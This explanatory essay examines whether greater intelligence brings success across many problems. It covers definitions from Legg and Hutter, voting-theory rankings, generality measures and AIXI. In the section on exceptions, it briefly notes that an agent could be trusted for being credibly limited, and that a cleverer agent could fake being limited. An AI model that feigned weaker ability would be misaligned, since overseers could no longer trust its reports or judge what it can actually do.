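# Does greater intelligence reliably bring success across many kinds of problems?

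## The claim and the ideas it rests on

People commonly describe intelligence as the ability to solve problems, and greater intelligence as the ability to solve more kinds of problems. They usually also claim that a more intelligent person, animal or machine does better on average than a less intelligent one, even if it sometimes fails where the other succeeds. This claim matters to psychologists, who use test scores to predict school results, and to artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, who want to know what a more capable system could do outside the tasks they tested it on.

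*Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the idea with two people who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises the routes from home to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office. Beth studies a map until she knows the layout. Alice may well be faster on her own routes, and Beth has to spend longer planning her trips. But Beth can drive anywhere, and her knowledge carries over to related tasks, such as avoiding rush-hour traffic or designing a street layout for another town. Beth can solve a wider class of problems, but whether she does better on average depends on which trips the two of them make, and on what "better" and "average" mean.

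### Two readings

The claim can mean two different things, depending on how intelligence is defined. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) set out the case that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that performs as well as people on a wide range of tasks, might threaten humanity's existence. It paraphrased the computer scientist Shane Legg as defining intelligence as the ability to do well on a broad range of cognitive tasks. In June 2021, a commenter writing as Linch on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that Legg's own wording, written with Marcus Hutter, was different: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

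Linch then asked whether, on Legg's definition, being smarter could ever leave an agent worse off in expectation. It could not, because an agent that does worse overall is less intelligent by definition. Suppose three strategies bring payoffs of 10, −10 and 20 in all environments. The strategy that gets −10 counts as the least intelligent, even if the reasoning behind it was more sophisticated, or used more computing power, than the reasoning that led to 10. Linch thought it natural to expect that intelligence leads to good outcomes, but wanted a definition that would "leave open this question as an empirical hypothesis".

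If intelligence means success across environments, the claim is true by definition. But intelligence can also mean a set of mental abilities, such as memory, planning and abstract reasoning. Whether those abilities bring success is a question of fact, and the answer could be no, or could differ from one kind of environment to another.

Ngo agreed that a definition in terms of cognitive processes would be better, but for a different reason. Ngo thought it would give more insight into how an AGI might work, even if both definitions ranked all possible agents identically. Linch cared more about the cases where the rankings differ. Both concluded that the disagreement was probably unimportant. But the choice of definition is crucial when asking whether intelligence brings success, because the question can't be tested if the definition already settles the answer.

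The wording that Linch quoted came out of *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a survey of 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Legg and Hutter found three recurring features. Intelligence is a property of an individual agent as it interacts with its surroundings, it is related to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and surroundings. Their own definition combines these features.

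The collection contains both readings. A statement with 52 expert signatories lists abilities including reasoning, planning, thinking abstractly and learning quickly, while the psychologist Lewis Terman named only the ability to carry on abstract thinking. The AI researchers tend to define intelligence by success. Ben Goertzel wrote of achieving complex goals in complex environments, and Marvin Minsky of solving hard problems. Some entries combine the two readings. For the psychologist Dean Simonton, intelligence is a set of cognitive capacities, including memory and problem solving, that enable a person to thrive in any environment. That definition assumes the factual claim that these capacities do enable people to thrive.

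In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) deliberately define intelligence by success rather than by the capacities that produce it, such as reasoning and planning. They don't specify which capacities an agent must have. The useful capacities depend on the task, and a machine might succeed through ones that people lack. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky similarly criticizes dictionaries' and psychologists' definitions as "black boxes containing human parts".

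Ordinary usage, by contrast, tends to separate intelligence from success. A comment on the essay *disentangling competence and intelligence* gives the example of a weak-willed person, who may be highly intelligent and still fail to reach their goals. The psychologist Cyril Burt, another contributor to the collection, likewise wanted measurements of a child's intelligence to exclude the effects of zeal, interest and industry, all of which affect success. Definitions based on mental abilities are also still used for machines. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten cognitive components taken from a leading theory of human mental abilities, each worth 10% of the total. The weakness of this approach is that there is no agreed account of these abilities beyond the list that comes from testing humans. Ngo acknowledged this in a podcast interview, AXRP's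 *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022): "I think we just don't understand what general intelligence really is."

### Agents, environments and problems

Comparing the two readings requires a few terms, most of which Legg and Hutter borrow from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and reward. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. Beth is an agent because she sees a junction and turns left. The environment is everything the agent interacts with. After each action, it returns a new observation and a reward, a number that indicates how well things are going. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because an agent may not understand language. For example, a trainer can't explain a goal to a dog but can give it a treat when it does the right thing.

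In the exchange with Linch, Ngo pointed out two features of this set-up that surprise newcomers. The first is that the goal belongs to the environment, because the environment determines what earns a reward. A problem is an environment together with a goal, so driving to the hardware store and driving to the office are different problems even if they use the same streets. The second is that the agent's body and possessions also belong to the environment. If Alice has the faster car, she may arrive first, but the car is part of her environment, so a fair comparison gives both drivers the same car.

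The informal wording does not make this clear, and critics have objected to it. A forum post, *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources*, observes that a billion dollars would greatly increase anyone's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments without making them any smarter. In *the mistake of conflating intelligence*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recounts defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, and being asked whether Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world. A reply to the forum post offers an answer that applies to both objections. Money and high office are resources that a person has in one particular state of the world. Legg and Hutter's measure covers how well an agent would do across all environments, including those where it starts with neither.

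That answer works well for money but less well for charisma or physical strength, which seem as much a part of a person as memory does. The post's author objected that in humans all of these are based in the body, and the person replying agreed that the boundary becomes fuzzy once the agent is a physical part of the world. So the line between agent and environment is partly a modelling choice, and moving it changes what counts as intelligence.

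### Value and luck

Value is the success an agent can expect in a given environment, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. For a driver with an errand, it could be the probability of arriving on time. Legg and Hutter use a game to show why the definition refers to expected success. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". A player who answers "Yes" gets the note, and a player who answers "No" loses it. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player says "Yes" every time. The player does not know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says "Yes" to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who has not noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. Saying "Yes" was still the intelligent choice given what the player knew, so one unlucky result does not count against the claim, though a lower expected success would.

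An agent's value also depends on how many rounds are counted. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round. A second agent explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every later round. After 100 rounds the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer catches up only at round 640 and stays ahead after that. Beth is like the explorer when she is still at home with her map and Alice is already at the shops. If both stay in a town for only a week, Alice's method may be better. Legg and Hutter address this problem by allowing only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so the timing of rewards is part of each environment and value always lies between 0 and 1.

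### What an average is taken over

An average over problems needs a distribution, a set of weights that fix how much each problem counts. Changing the distribution can reverse the result. Suppose Alice arrives on time with probability 0.95 on her three memorised routes and 0.20 on any other trip, while Beth manages 0.85 everywhere. If nine trips in ten are on Alice's routes, Alice averages 0.875 and beats Beth. If only half are, Alice averages 0.575 and Beth wins. Their averages are equal when about 87% of trips are on the memorised routes. Beth does not dominate Alice, because that would require doing at least as well on every trip and better on some. She has an average advantage under some distributions and a disadvantage under others, although she is the more general navigator under all of them.

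One could settle the weights for two drivers in one town by recording their trips, but there is no such record for intelligence in general. Legg and Hutter want to count every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, halving it for each extra bit of complexity.

Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in a chosen language, that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. Similarly, a few lines of code can draw a town whose streets form a regular grid, but a program that draws an old town of crooked lanes has to list them one by one. Switching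 to a different programming language adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. Every object has an exact complexity in a given language, but no general procedure can compute it, so in practice one can only approximate it.

The preference for simplicity is there because Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards, on average, the use of Occam's razor, the habit of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. They regard this habit as a central part of intelligent behaviour. For example, a driver who has passed First, Second and Third Street expects Fourth Street next, though nothing she has seen rules out a different name. A complex environment can still be easy. A town's streets could form a maze, but if every shop sold everything, even a driver with no sense of direction could buy her groceries.

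### Three possible exceptions

Ngo and Linch's exchange raised three kinds of case in which greater intelligence might not pay off. The simplest is an environment that punishes intelligence. Ngo's example was "Omega penalises all smart agents", where Omega is an all-knowing figure from philosophers' thought experiments. In the town, a mayor might fine anyone who has learned the map. Because such environments are possible, no agent can count on its intelligence everywhere, but each one affects average success only in proportion to its weight in the average. Linch thought cases like this were too contrived to be very interesting, and suggested restricting the question to environments that "plausibly reflect actual questions that might naturally arise in the real world".

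Ngo also described environments with several crucial considerations, facts that overturn a plan once the agent notices them. Noticing each one takes a different level of intelligence, so success rises and falls as intelligence grows. Suppose Alice keeps to the main road and takes ten minutes. Beth spots a shorter way through the back streets but does not know that a school there lets out at three, so she takes twenty. A driver who knew both the map and the school timetable would take eight.

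Ngo saw two ways that extra thinking could make an agent do worse across environments as a whole. Either someone has picked the environments in a contrived way, which a wider set would fix, or the extra memory or computing power has put the agent in a "valley of bad thinking". Ngo was willing to say that the addition had made an agent in the valley less intelligent. That reply preserves the definition but undermines the factual claim, because an agent with more mental ability would be doing worse.

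Linch's own example was an agent whom others trust because it is credibly less able. A shopkeeper lending out a van might prefer Alice, who can find her way only to the three places she knows. Linch found it odd to insist that such an agent is smarter on some deeper level, but accepted that an agent clever enough to fake being limited would be smarter on either definition. Unlike Omega, people with reasons to be wary are an ordinary part of life, so this exception is harder to dismiss as contrived.

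### Four views

Writers take four broad positions on the claim. Legg and Hutter define the more intelligent agent as the one with the higher average success, so if they are right, the claim is true by definition. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents intelligence as a general cause of success, a capacity for learning that let people build moon rockets although their ancestors never faced such a task. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) deny that any problem solver is general, and hold that people are specialists who cannot see their own blind spots. Patel argues that something other than intelligence usually limits success, because power comes mostly from the authority and trust to get many people to work together.

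## What it means to solve a wider class of problems

Beth seems to solve a wider class of problems than Alice because she can drive to more places. "Wider" could mean at least six things: doing at least as well on every problem, solving more problems, having a higher average score, doing better on most problems, solving harder problems, or being able to learn to solve more problems. Which agent ranks first can depend on the meaning used, even when everyone agrees on the scores.

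Suppose three people repair things for a living. The table lists five jobs from easiest to hardest and gives each person's value on each job, which here is the probability of a successful repair. A job counts as solved if that probability is above 0.5.

| Repairer | Bicycle puncture | Dripping tap | Washing machine | Car gearbox | Lift | Jobs solved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 4 | 0.48 |
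| Dev | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Erin | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.46 |

Carla solves the most jobs and Dev has the highest average. Erin has the lowest average, but she beats each of the others on three jobs out of five, and only she is likely to repair a lift.

### Doing better on every problem

The strictest meaning of "wider" is dominance. It lets us compare repairers without deciding how much each job matters, because a repairer who dominated the others would have an average at least as high as theirs under any weights. But dominance leaves most pairs of agents unranked. Dev is better than Erin at punctures and worse at lifts, so neither dominates the other, and the same is true of the other two pairs in the table.

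If the set of problems is large enough, dominance cannot rank any agent above another. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this for the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. Any two agents that behave differently will at some point choose different actions after identical histories. One can construct an environment that reproduces this history, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that makes the first agent's choice, and nothing to any other. The first agent does better there, so the second cannot dominate it. Leike and Hutter call such environments "buddy environments", and every agent has them. The mayor who fines anyone who has learned the map creates one for Alice. The environments in the proof are simple, so excluding complicated environments would not change the result.

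Dominance can still be useful for a short list of problems fixed in advance. Otherwise, a comparison has to allow gains on some problems to outweigh losses on others. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* notes that a significant increase in value in many environments may be desirable even if it causes a small decrease in a few others. Counts and averages are two ways to weigh these gains against the losses.

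### Counting problems and averaging scores

Carla solves the most jobs, but the count depends on the threshold. If a probability above 0.3 were enough, Dev would solve all five jobs, Carla four and Erin three. The count also depends on how the work is divided. Repairing a lift could count as one job or as three (the motor, the doors and the brakes). If Erin can do all three, she now solves five jobs and Carla still solves four, even though their abilities haven't changed.

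The same difficulty affects attempts to grade AI systems by breadth. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five levels of generality. An agent at the lowest level masters a single task, such as one game. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises the fourth level as success in the majority of human cognitive task domains, and the fifth as success in all of them. Whether a system reaches the fourth level depends on the list of domains. A program that masters chess, Go and draughts succeeds in one domain if the list groups board games together, and in three if it counts each game separately.

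Averages depend on the same choices. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that two hundred tasks may look different yet test the same skill, and an ordinary average then counts that skill two hundred times. Their remedy, Nash averaging, uses an imaginary game in which one player picks agents and an opponent picks the tasks that are hardest for them. The weights for the average come from the game's equilibrium, where neither player can gain by switching. Copies of a task share one task's weight, so adding them doesn't change the result. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published results on 54 Atari video games, humans tied with the best programs of the time. They concluded that programs had seemed better than people because the collection contained too many games that suited programs.

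Nash averaging has drawbacks too. When Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) used it in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* to compare eight programs on the same 54 games, it gave weight to only four of the games. It also prevents the person who wants the comparison from choosing the weights, even though someone whose customers mostly have punctures, for example, has a good reason to count punctures heavily.

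A weighted average makes that choice explicit. As with Alice and Beth's trips, the weights can reverse the ranking. Erin overtakes Dev if punctures and taps make up less than a quarter of the work. The best-known average of this kind is Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence. Choosing a set of test problems also sets weights, since every problem left out gets a weight of zero. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) showed that picking different benchmark tasks can change which machine-learning method looks better.

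### Winning on most problems

An average makes sense only if the scores share a scale. Lanctot and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary pentathlon of archery, basketball, cycling, synchronised swimming and tennis. Adding a cycling time to a swimmer's mark for artistic expression would be meaningless. But one can still compare two agents event by event, and say that one solves a wider class of problems if it beats the other in more events.

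This works for two agents but can fail for three. Suppose that on three environments, A scores 3, 1 and 2, B scores 2, 3 and 1, and C scores 1, 2 and 3. A scores higher than B on the first and third environments, B scores higher than C on the first and second, and C scores higher than A on the second and third. Each agent beats one of the others two to one and loses to the other two to one, so there is no best agent. All three average 2. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same cycle in elections in 1785.

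Cycles do occur in practice. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example from the board game Go, in which one version of AlphaGo won 70% of its games against a second version, the second won every game against a program called Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the first. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) compared language models on 57 academic subjects, with measures such as accuracy, speed and answer length each counting as one vote, and found cycles in 51 subjects. Because the votes were measures of performance rather than separate problems, this result does not show how often problems themselves produce cycles.

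Agents can rank very differently from problem to problem without forming a cycle. In Lanctot and colleagues' Atari data, the eight programs ranked in a different order on each of the 54 games, yet one program, Rainbow, beat each of the others on most games. When there is a cycle, Lanctot and colleagues favour the maximal lotteries method, which gives each agent a probability instead of a rank. In the example above, A, B and C would each get one third. These probabilities describe the situation accurately, but they don't identify which agent solves the wider class of problems.

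No method of counting wins fully solves this. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three candidates and a finite number of voters, no voting rule can meet four conditions at once. If agents are the candidates and problems are the voters, the conditions are that the rule produces a consistent ranking whatever the results; that A ranks above B if A does better on every problem; that the order of A and B depends only on how those two did against each other on each problem; and that no single problem always determines the ranking. Gordienko and colleagues show that cycles disappear if the results have enough structure, for example if one can line up the agents so that, on every measure, performance falls steadily on either side of a single peak. An average avoids Arrow's theorem by using the size of each win, but that again requires a common scale.

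### Alexander's election

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, found another way to avoid Arrow's theorem, which assumes a finite number of voters. There are infinitely many possible environments, so Alexander treats them as the voters in an election between two agents. An environment's vote goes to whichever agent earns more total reward in it, or to a tie if they earn the same.

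With infinitely many voters, "more than half" has no clear meaning, so we need another way to decide which sets of environments win. One way is to use an ultrafilter, a collection of winning sets that satisfies four conditions. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, explain these conditions by calling the winning sets majorities. The empty set is not a majority. Adding environments to a majority leaves it a majority. For any set, either the set itself or everything outside it is a majority. The environments shared by any two majorities also form a majority.

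The last condition can fail in an ordinary election, where two majorities of 51% might share only 2% of the voters. Alexander needs it to prevent cycles. If A beats B on one majority of environments and B beats C on another, then A beats C on every environment in both. Those shared environments are themselves a majority, so A beats C overall.

The cycle with three environments shows why this requires infinitely many voters. A beats B on environments 1 and 3, and B beats C on environments 1 and 2. If both pairs are majorities, then environment 1, the only one they share, is a majority by itself and decides every election. Any finite list of environments has such a dictator. Alexander proves that this would be a poor test of intelligence, because for any agent in any one environment, there is another agent that takes the same actions and earns the same reward while ignoring everything it observes.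 With an infinite list, some ultrafilters, called free ultrafilters, have no dictator. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist and that nobody can exhibit a specific one, so Alexander's comparison is a theoretical tool that no one could use to score real agents.

The approach yields theorems, including one about teams. The team of P and Q looks at its first observation, which is a number, and then acts as P forever if the number is even and as Q forever if it is odd. Alexander proves that if P is more intelligent than R, and Q is more intelligent than S, then the team of P and Q is more intelligent than the team of R and S. Either the environments that open with an even number form a majority, or those that open with an odd number do. Suppose the even ones do. P beats R on some majority, so P also beats R on the even environments within it, which again form a majority. On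 those environments the first team acts as P and the second acts as R, so the first team beats the second.

The theorem fails for average scores, even though it sounds obvious. Suppose that even and odd environments count equally, and that R and S score 0.5 everywhere. P scores 0.4 on even environments and 1.0 on odd ones, while Q does the reverse. P and Q each average 0.7, so P beats R and Q beats S. But their team uses P on even environments and Q on odd ones, where each does worse, so it scores 0.4 everywhere, while the team of R and S scores 0.5.

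Alexander's comparison has a serious weakness as an account of "wider". Alexander also proves that such a team always ties with one of its two members. If P succeeded only on even environments and Q only on odd ones, their team would succeed on all of them, but it would rank level with either P or Q, depending on the ultrafilter. This is because the ultrafilter must disregard either the even environments or the odd ones. The choice of ultrafilter therefore affects the ranking as the choice of weights affects an average, but more drastically. Alexander accepts that different ultrafilters rank agents differently, and suggests that they may measure different types of intelligence.

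The size of a win also makes no difference. Earning 10,000 more reward than a rival counts the same as earning 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by arguing that one could multiply all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 without changing anything else about it.

### Reaching harder problems

If a wider class means one that includes harder problems, Erin ranks first because only she can fix the lift. But it would be odd to call her a general repairer when she can't fix a puncture. A 2021 measure of generality deals with this by separating how hard a problem an agent can solve from how evenly it succeeds on problems up to that difficulty.

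The measure defines capability as the area under a curve that plots an agent's average success at each level of difficulty. If difficulty runs from 0 to 10, an agent that solves everything up to level 5 and nothing beyond it has a capability of 5. So does an agent that solves half the problems at every level, and so does one that fails everything up to level 5 and solves everything above it.

These three agents differ in generality, which is 1 divided by a quantity called spread. If C is capability and D is the average difficulty of the problems that the agent solves, then:

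spread = √(C × (2D − C))

The agent that solves everything up to level 5 has a D of 2.5, so its spread is zero and its generality is infinite. The agent that solves half the problems at every level has a D of 5, a spread of 5 and a generality of 0.2. The peculiar agent has a D of 7.5, a spread of about 7.1 and a generality of about 0.14. On a rescaled version of generality that runs from −1 to +1, the three agents score +1, 0 and −1.

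A fully general agent in this sense is predictable, because if it solves a problem, it solves every easier one. Dominance also becomes possible again, since the more capable of two fully general agents solves everything the other solves. The measure describes a single agent, whereas *g*, the common factor behind people's scores on different mental tests, describes a pattern across a group.

If the five repair jobs are equal steps on a difficulty scale from 0 to 5, capability is five times the average, which gives 3.2 for Dev, 2.4 for Carla and 2.3 for Erin. Their spreads are about 1.5, 2.0 and 3.1 respectively. Dev is therefore the most capable and the most general, while Erin is last on both counts despite reaching the hardest job.

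Researchers have applied the measure to people, animals and AI systems, and found that capability and generality do not always go together. When 496 people attempted 23 maze puzzles, the correlation between capability and rescaled generality was only 0.03. About 13% of them had negative generality, meaning that they tended to fail on the easier mazes. In a test on letter sequences, two programs that looked for arithmetic progressions solved some difficult sequences but missed simple ones with other patterns. Both were less general than most of the 48 people who took the test. Ten rats had to tell new odours from as many as 71 earlier ones. Most had low generality, because their success depended little on how many odours they had to remember.

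In an image-recognition test, people scored highest on both capability and generality. People and macaques consistently scored above 0.6 on the easiest images, which none of six neural networks did. Capability and generality had a correlation of 0.92, but much of this may be due to the narrow range of difficulty and the pooling of data from many individuals. Across all the tests, more capable subjects were rarely less general, which is evidence against the idea that high ability usually means less breadth.

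The AI systems in those tests are now old. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) covers newer systems, though it compares kinds of ability instead of levels of difficulty. These systems had similar strengths and weaknesses. Language and knowledge of facts and concepts were among their strongest abilities, while planning and keeping track of hidden objects were among their weakest. The two Gemini 3 models scored highest overall. The better systems in this group were mostly better at all the kinds of ability, but they still had gaps between their strong and weak areas.

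*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) argues that AI evaluation should rest on generality, measured along a difficulty curve, because talk of an underlying "intelligence" adds nothing to what the curve shows. This avoids having to list domains, but the results depend on how difficulty is defined. In one comparison of 419 programs that classify flowers, the most general was a kind of decision tree under one definition of difficulty and a support vector machine, a quite different type of program, under another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) partly addresses this problem with 18 separate scales for rating what a question demands, whose levels don't depend on which systems take the test. But producing a single ranking would still require deciding how to combine the scales.

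### Learning more problems

The table of repairers shows what each can do today. Carla can't repair a lift, but she might learn to in a month, while Erin might never learn to repair taps. If "wider" refers to what an agent could learn, Carla may rank first. By this standard, a newborn baby has a far wider range than a chess program, although the program solves more problems now. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently an agent acquires new skills, and Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace generality with adaptability as the goal for AI.

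The distinction depends partly on how long performance is scored, as it did for the agent that explored for 80 rounds. If Carla's month of learning counts as part of the problem, her ability to learn raises her value.

However, a high score doesn't prove that an agent can learn. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that copies the best possible agent for a fixed number of steps by looking up each action in a stored table. After that, it always takes the same action. Rewards far enough in the future count for very little in their framework, so with a long enough table the agent can get as close to the top score as one likes. But the table needs an entry for every history the agent might meet, and with ten possible observations at each step, there are 10²⁰ different sequences of 20 observations.

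### What "effectively" adds

Limits on memory and computation rule out giant tables, which is one reason to say that an intelligent agent solves problems *effectively*. A time limit is just as important. Without one, a person who tries every code on a combination lock would open just as many locks as a skilled locksmith. At one code per second, trying all 10,000 codes on a four-digit lock takes less than three hours. The same method would eventually open a twelve-digit lock, but it could take more than 30,000 years.

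Changing the time limit can change which model does best. In Gordienko and colleagues' results for formal logic, GPT-4 scored 0.65 for accuracy and took 0.49 seconds on average, while Qwen1.5 scored 0.49 and took 0.32 seconds. GPT-4 is the better choice with a limit of half a second per question, but if the limit were 0.4 seconds, it would typically run out of time and Qwen1.5 would not.

Limits on data have a similar effect. Suppose Carla can learn to repair a new kind of machine after ten practice jobs, while Erin needs a thousand but ends up better at it. Carla will be able to repair more of the machines in a workshop that gets a new model every month, but Erin will do better in one that has serviced the same model for twenty years.

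## Intelligence defined as average success across environments

The ranking of the three repairers changed with the list of jobs, the weight on each job and the time limit. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition, without such adjustable settings, that could place people, dogs, flies and computer programs on the same scale. Their proposal, universal intelligence, is a weighted average of an agent's value over all environments a computer could simulate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses this definition to describe a continuum from human-level AI to superintelligence, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this approach among the closest to a consensus.

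### Building the formula

Legg and Hutter write the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after each action. V(π, μ) is the agent's value in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest program, and 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight. An environment whose shortest program has 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024. Σ sums the weighted values over all environments.

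The definition counts only environments with computable probabilities. These environments can still involve chance, because a computer can work out that a coin has a one-half probability of landing heads even though it can't compute how each toss will land. Without the restriction, most environments would be infinitely complex and offer an agent little structure to learn from. Legg and Hutter point out that a computer could simulate every law of standard physics, so the restriction probably doesn't exclude the real world.

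Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight to reward the use of Occam's razor. Intelligence tests also reward it, for example when they ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. Most people answer 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, and its fifth is 58. Test designers mark 10 as correct because they expect an intelligent person to prefer the simpler rule. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for each extra bit because a bit has two possible values, so someone who wrote programs by tossing a coin would produce any particular 10-bit program once in 1,024 attempts on average.

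Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, objected that this applies Occam's razor to the wrong thing. The razor favours short answers, but the programs in the formula are questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. Hibbard conceded that weights can't keep rising with length, because with infinitely many environments and a finite total weight, they must shrink towards zero as complexity grows. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but also rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

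### How the measure ranks agents

Legg and Hutter test their formula by checking whether it ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest, except for agents that try to fail. It does well where every action earns a reward, but it can't exploit even the simplest pattern.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, also scores very low. It plays chess well, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter note that if the rules of chess changed, the champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until it was reprogrammed.

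A much simpler program scores higher than Deep Blue on this measure. It keeps a table of the rewards each action has brought after each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record, and otherwise it acts at random. This works because almost any environment has some regularity that it can use.

Two improvements raise its score further. The first is a longer memory. Suppose an environment gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. The best policy is to alternate between "up" and "down", but the crude program can't learn this because its table doesn't account for its previous action. A version that stores the last two rounds can learn to alternate.

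The other improvement is looking ahead. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom earns a small reward and climbing earns nothing, but sliding down in the next round earns a large one. Climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for two rounds. A program that counts only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from an occasional random climb, while one that adds up the next two rewards climbs.

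Legg and Hutter rank these programs by arguing from what each can exploit, not by calculating scores, and they say such arguments become difficult for more complex agents. They don't know where humans would rank. Humans would do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses, so some learning programs might not be far behind.

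AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, ranks highest. It starts by treating each environment's weight as the probability that it is in that environment. After every observation, it updates these probabilities, raising them for environments where the observation was likely and lowering them for the others. It then considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI because the weights are incomputable, and even if they were known, the calculation would take far too long.

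### What follows from the definition

An agent with higher universal intelligence than another has, by definition, higher average success under these weights, so no observation could show otherwise. AIXI also ranks first by definition, since it maximises expected reward under the weights that the measure uses. Jan Leike, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves that an agent has the highest score exactly when it maximises expected reward under those weights, and calls the result unsurprising given how Legg and Hutter defined the score.

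A high average score does not guarantee success in any particular environment. Even AIXI scores below 1, because one computable environment never gives any reward, and even the worst agent scores above 0, because another gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Agents can also beat AIXI in environments they already know about. Hibbard remarks in his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), that nobody would want to ride in a car with AIXI driving. Google's driving system starts with a great deal of knowledge about roads that AIXI would have to learn, though AIXI would do better in environments unrelated to driving.

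To see how the average works, suppose there are only three environments, with unrealistically low complexities to keep the arithmetic easy. A specialist plays perfect chess and does nothing else, while a generalist is mediocre at everything.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Maze | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | 0.4 |
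| Chess | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0.4 |
| **Total score** | | | **0.125** | **0.35** |

The generalist is more intelligent by this measure, and someone who had to bet on an environment drawn with these weights should back it. Someone who knew that the next problem was chess should back the specialist. (The weights add up to 0.875, so the true averages are about 0.14 and 0.40, but the order is the same.)

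### Changing the language

Complexity depends on the language used to write the programs. Suppose a second language has a one-bit command for chess and needs three bits for the coin game, while the maze still takes two. Chess now has a weight of 1/2 and the coin game 1/8. The specialist scores 0.5 and the generalist still scores 0.35, so the specialist now counts as more intelligent, although neither agent has changed.

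Changing the language can add at most a fixed number of bits to any complexity, but that limit doesn't prevent this. Here no complexity changed by more than two bits. Because complexity is an exponent in the formula, though, a two-bit change multiplies or divides a weight by four. If translating between two languages takes 100 bits, an environment's weight could change by a factor of about 10³⁰.

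Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of language can change the ranking. They suggested allowing only simple languages, and expected that switching between these would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Hibbard showed that some restriction is essential, because for any environment and any ε > 0, there is a language in which every agent's score equals half its value in that one environment plus a non-negative amount smaller than ε.

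In the new language, the one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment. A program that begins with one to ten zeros followed by a 1 does nothing. A program that begins with eleven zeros runs whatever follows them as an ordinary program in the old language, so old programs become only eleven bits longer. Every other environment is still available, but together they have less than a thousandth of the weight. If the chosen environment is chess, a perfect chess computer scores at least 0.5, and an agent that excels at everything except chess, where it always loses, scores less than 0.001.

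Even in a reasonable language, a finite number of environments determine nearly all of an agent's score. Hibbard pointed out that a few lucky early choices in simple environments could give a less intelligent agent a lead that a more intelligent one could never overcome by doing well in very hard environments.

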